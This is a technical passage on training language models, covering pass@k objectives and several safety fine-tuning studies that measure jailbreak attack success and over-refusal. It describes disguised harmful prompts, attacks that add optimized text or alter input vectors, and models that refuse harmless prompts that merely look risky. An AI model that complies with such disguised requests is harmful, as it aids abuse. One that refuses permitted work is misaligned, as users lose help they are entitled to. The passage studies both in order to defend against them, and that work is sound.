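In the methods so far, each response earns its own score and the group supplies only the baseline. Some objectives score the set as a whole. If users can sample k answers and keep any that passes a test, for example, pass@k matters more than the quality of a single answer. For a prompt with success rate p, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its gradient is

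$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient reweighted in proportion to the chance that the other k − 1 responses all fail. For k = 4, the weight is 2.9 at a success rate of 10%, 0.5 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%. Training for pass@k therefore concentrates on hard prompts and gives very little weight to those the model usually solves.

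*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of this gradient from n sampled responses. Each correct response gets a reward of k/n. Each incorrect response gets k/n times the chance that k − 1 responses drawn from the rest of the group include at least one correct response. With four responses and k = 2, the rewards are as follows.

| Correct responses out of 4 | Reward of a correct response | Reward of a wrong response |
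|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When three of the four responses are correct, any pair that includes the wrong one also contains a correct one, so training does not discourage the wrong response. It would discourage the same response in a group with fewer correct ones. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) covers graded scores, for which the objective is the best score among k responses.

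Other methods try to keep correct responses varied, which should also raise pass@k. Plyusov and colleagues compared several on their 7-billion-parameter model, with groups of eight.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| Extra reward for unlikely correct responses | 37.1 | 69.1 |
| Bonus for varied output (entropy) | 37.8 | 69.5 |
| Penalty for leaving the reference model | 37.2 | 72.0 |
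| Differential smoothing | 37.7 | 73.8 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 |

All five raised pass@256 by at least five points with little or no loss in pass@1. Differential smoothing, a 2025 method designed to keep the model from narrowing to a few solutions, did best on pass@256, and F-GRPO did best on pass@1. A plain penalty for moving away from the reference model came second on pass@256, although it does not compare responses.

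A fall in pass@k does not always mean that the model has lost variety. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a model to solve mazes with only one accepted path, so it had no alternative solutions to lose. Pass@k still dropped early in training because the model became less able to find the path in some mazes. F-GRPO reduced the drop and finished with a pass@256 of 76% to 97% across group sizes from 4 to 128, compared with 67% to 77% for GRPO.

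## Safety fine-tuning with contrastive losses and mixed batches

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The model may still comply with a harmful request, often because someone has disguised it, for instance as role play. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of such attempts that produce a harmful response. The model may also refuse a harmless request that looks harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. This error is called over-refusal. Reducing one error often increases the other. In the extreme case, a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but also refuses every harmless request.

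Most safety fine-tuning uses a separable loss that raises the probability of a good response to each prompt. Some newer methods instead compare harmful prompts with harmless ones.

### The average harmful example as a target

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, train a model's internal representations, the vectors its layers compute for a prompt and response. Write $h_i$ and $b_i$ for the original model's representations of a harmful and a benign example, $h'_i$ and $b'_i$ for those of the model in training, and $\bar h'$ for the average of $h'_i$ over the batch. The two main parts of the loss are

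$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; d(h'_i, \bar h') - d(h'_i, h_i) + m_h\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; d(b'_i, b_i) - d(b'_i, \bar h') + m_b\big)$$

The distance d combines Euclidean and cosine distance, and $m_h$ and $m_b$ are margins. This is a triplet loss because each term compares an anchor with one positive and one negative. The loss moves a harmful example's representation toward the batch's average harmful representation and away from its own original representation. It keeps a benign example's representation near the original and away from the harmful average. A third part penalizes changes in the model's output on benign examples.

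Averaging over the harmful examples makes the loss depend on the batch. Each of the N harmful examples in a batch contributes 1/N of its own target. If there were only one, it would be its own target, and that target would not pull it in any direction. KTO's reference point needs at least two examples for a similar reason.

Simko and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign examples, with a batch size of 16. They compared the result with two earlier defenses, circuit breakers and RepBend. Circuit breakers push harmful representations away from their original direction, and RepBend also makes those representations more alike. One version of the triplet defense adds adversarial training, in which a small module alters the model's internal representations to produce harder harmful examples. The table gives success rates for attacks that optimize text added to the prompt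 and attacks that change the model's input vectors directly. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are automated judges of harmfulness.

| Defense | Added text, HarmBench | Input vectors, HarmBench | Input vectors, StrongREJECT | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8 | 90.2 | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| RepBend | 11.3 | 73.2 | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| Triplet | 0.0 | 65.9 | 12.2 | 74.3 |
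| Triplet, adversarial | 3.8 | 75.6 | 4.9 | 74.9 |

The judges disagree because HarmBench tends to count a response as harmful based on its opening words, even if the rest is incoherent. The counts are also small, since 12.2% and 4.9% on the input-vector attacks correspond to five and two of 41 harmful behaviors. On Mistral 7B, the triplet defense beat circuit breakers on StrongREJECT (34.1% against 41.5%) but did worse on HarmBench (97.6% against 85.4%).

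General knowledge barely changed in either model. But the capability tests use ordinary questions, so they reveal little about whether the models refuse harmless prompts that look harmful.

An ablation on Llama 3 removed the terms that use the harmful average.

| Use of the harmful average | Input vectors, StrongREJECT | Added text (a simpler attack), HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 7.1 |
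| Pulls harmful examples together | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| Also pushes benign examples away | 12.2 | 0.0 |

Without the harmful average, the loss is separable. In the ablation, most of the improvement came from pulling harmful examples together, while pushing benign examples away had mixed effects. This does not show that the target has to come from the current batch, because removing the average also removes the goal of pulling harmful examples together. A running average over many batches would keep that goal and remove most of the dependence on the current batch. Simko and colleagues left other targets to future work and did not vary the batch size in their ablation.

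### An illustration with harm and topic

A batch-mean target could teach the model the wrong distinction. Suppose a representation has only two coordinates. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for benign ones, and the second is 1 for chemistry and −1 for cooking. A simplified loss takes the average squared distance of the harmful prompts from their batch mean and subtracts the average squared distance of the benign prompts from that mean.

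In one batch, every harmful prompt is about chemistry and every benign prompt is about cooking. In the other, half the prompts of each kind are about chemistry and half about cooking. The table shows how the loss changes if the model strengthens or erases a coordinate.

| Change to the representations | Loss, separate topics | Loss, matched topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −1 |
| Double the harm coordinate | −8 | −4 |
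| Double the topic coordinate | −17 | −1 |
| Double topic and erase harm | −16 | 0 |

When harmful and benign prompts cover separate topics, the model gains more from strengthening the topic coordinate than the harm coordinate. It can erase the harm coordinate and still reach −16. A harmless chemistry question would then have the same representation as a harmful chemistry question, and a harmful question about cooking would pass as benign. When the topics are matched, strengthening the topic coordinate no longer helps. Doubling it moves benign prompts farther from the harmful mean but spreads the harmful prompts by the same amount, so the two effects cancel.

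A matched dataset can still have unmatched batches. Suppose the dataset has equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt, but its batches alternate between harmful chemistry with benign cooking and harmful cooking with benign chemistry. Every batch then has the losses in the first column. Shuffling the prompts into matched batches gives the losses in the second column. So does replacing the batch mean with the mean of all harmful prompts in the dataset. In a random batch with n prompts of each kind, topic contributes −2/n to the loss on average. For n = 8, that is −0.25, compared with −1 from harm.

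The real loss uses margins, unequal weights and unsquared distances, so the topic effects would cancel only approximately. If every harmful prompt in the dataset is about chemistry, rearranging the batches cannot help.

No published experiment appears to have tested this kind of training with harmful and benign examples matched by topic. In the data used by Simko and colleagues, the benign examples are general conversations about subjects such as art and history, while the harmful ones come from collections of harmful requests and attacks. A model might therefore separate them by topic or style rather than by harm, much as a retrieval model can rule out negatives by recognizing which dataset they came from.

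The nearest evidence comes from classifiers that read a model's internal representations. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), such classifiers detected about 99% of malicious prompts from four collections, but their accuracy fell to between 8% and 25% on versions that controlled for surface patterns, because they had relied on phrasing and trigger words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that safety-trained models were more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled the cues they had learned to associate with refusal. Choosing benign training data to match those cues reduced over-refusal while keeping strong protection against attacks. Because that study changed the dataset, it does not show whether matching within each batch matters.

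### Contrasts with harmless prompts that look harmful

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) builds a contrastive loss around harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The method, GOAL, trains on 200 harmful prompts, 200 plainly harmless ones and 100 harmless ones that look risky. The contrastive loss separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones that look risky, which makes superficial cues less useful.

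The effective batch has four examples, and a random batch of that size would contain both kinds only 49% of the time. GOAL therefore compares each example with a memory bank of 128 stored representations, balanced between the two kinds. If the split is even, the bank has room for 64 of the dataset's 100 risky-looking prompts. The bank makes the comparisons depend much less on the current batch.

A second part, gradient projection, takes the gradients of risky-looking prompts and removes the directions that dominate the gradients of harmful prompts. GOAL computes these directions from a set of harmful prompts, so this part doesn't compare examples within a batch. The table gives the share of harmless but risky-looking prompts that each model answered, averaged over five tests.

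| Training | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.7 | 61.9 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| With the contrastive loss | 80.6 | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| With gradient projection | 82.8 | 87.4 | 86.8 |
| With both (GOAL) | 85.7 | 90.9 | 89.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement for the two Llama models, and the contrastive loss alone added only about a point. The models trained with GOAL still gave safe responses to 96% or 97% of the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a standard safety test.

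*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) uses a similar contrast to train a detector that classifies prompts before a model answers them. It trains the detector so that two prompts with the same label are more similar than a harmful prompt and a benign one. The loss compares every same-label pair in the batch with every harmful-benign pair. It most directly discourages grouping prompts by topic when the batch contains two harmful prompts on different topics, as well as a harmful and a benign prompt on the same topic.

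### Alternating attacks with harmless look-alikes

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained models on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts with an ordinary supervised loss. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts and kept those that sometimes led to harmful responses. This left 2,388 prompts for Llama 3 8B and 2,488 for Llama 3.2 3B. They then trained each model on either the hardest half or a random half of these prompts, using one of the model's own safe responses as the target.

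The mixed runs used the same harmful prompts in the same order, but alternated them one-to-one with harmless prompts framed like attacks. The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful prompts, and refusal rates on two kinds of harmless prompt.

| Model and training | Attack success | Refusal, attack-like | Refusal, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
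| 8B, hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| 8B, random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| 8B, hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| 8B, random half, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| 3B, original | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| 3B, random half | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| 3B, hardest half, mixed | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| 3B, random half, mixed | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Training only on harmful prompts nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the models then refused most harmless prompts that looked like attacks. Mixed batches reversed much of this over-refusal but raised the attack success rate by 2 to 6 points. Every model trained on mixed batches still refused more harmless prompts than the original model did. Among these models, those trained on the hardest prompts resisted attacks better, while those trained on random prompts refused fewer harmless prompts that looked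 like attacks.

On a second set of disguised prompts, the 8B model's attack success rate was 3.2% originally, 2.9% after mixed training on the hardest half and 4.4% after mixed training on the random half. So for this model, Gupta and colleagues are not quite right that attack success rates stayed well below the original model's on all three safety tests.

They argue that the harmless prompts have to look like attacks, because plain ones would not teach the model to separate framing from intent. No run mixed the harmful prompts with plain harmless ones, so their results do not test this claim.

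### How much safety data, and which

Fine-tuning a model for a task such as mathematics can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A common defense is to add safety data. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. Its method, also called DataRx, picks the harmful prompts for which the dataset's refusal differs most from the model's own response, measured in the model's internal representations. The table gives average attack success rates.

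| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by type of harm | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |

Fine-tuning on random examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, made all three models less safe, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy examples. Using only refusals of harmful requests, balanced by type of harm, prevented much of this damage. DataRx also uses only refusals, which probably explains some of its advantage over random selection.

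They also varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Lower attack success generally came with more over-refusal. With BeaverTails, a larger share of random examples made models less safe. With Aegis, a small share greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The best share therefore depends on the data and on how much over-refusal is acceptable.

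### Changing only which prompts share a batch

Neither mixing study isolates the effect of batch composition. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, adding harmless prompts changed the dataset, doubled the number of updates and changed each batch from ten harmful prompts to five harmful and five harmless. DataRx changed which safety examples the model saw and how many. With one safety example per 100, a random batch of 16 has none about 85% of the time, but the study did not compare spreading safety examples evenly across batches with clustering them.

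Both studies support conclusions about the contents of the dataset. Their losses are separable, but batch composition could still affect the result because each update changes the weights before the next one. Gupta and colleagues also used AdamW, which scales each update by the size of recent gradients, and that size depends on how prompts are grouped.

No published safety study appears to change only which examples share a batch. A simple version would train on the same harmful and harmless prompts in two runs, one with five of each in every batch and the other with batches of ten that alternate between all harmful and all harmless. Both runs would have the same number of updates. For the triplet loss, every batch could keep five of each, and the two runs would differ only in whether the topics of the harmful and harmless prompts match. The gradients could then differ even before the first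 update.

### Groups in which every response refuses or complies

In group-relative training, a group of responses provides no reward signal when all of them receive the same score. This matters most when every response complies with a harmful prompt, because the unsafe behavior then goes uncorrected. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in half of the groups of eight responses to harmful prompts, all eight were unsafe.

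The Beacon method adds a supervised loss on a safe reference response to each harmful prompt, which works whatever responses the group contains. It also scores responses to harmless prompts partly on usefulness, and keeps the model close to its original behavior only on harmless prompts. On a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary GRPO raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 25.6%, while Beacon left it at 0.4%.

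An ablation on Qwen3 8B separates some of these effects. Adding safe references alone raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%, but it also raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%. With only the other two changes, the share was also 50%, and over-refusal was 1.6%. Adding the references to that version cut the average error, which includes over-refusal, from 4.7% to 1.9%.

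A graded score can also produce a signal when all the responses refuse. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewards responses with low entropy, meaning the model was confident about each next token. Safety-trained models tend to be more confident when they refuse than when they comply with a harmful request. If four refusals have entropies of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then makes the last refusal less likely, even though it is safe, because the model was more confident in the others. In a group where every response complies, the same rule would reinforce the response with the lowest entropy.

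The method raised the average share of attacks that Llama 3.1 8B resisted from 84.3% to 99.1%, with little change in general abilities. The reward does not depend on whether a prompt is harmful, so it could also favor confident refusals of harmless prompts. The main comparison did not include a test of over-refusal.
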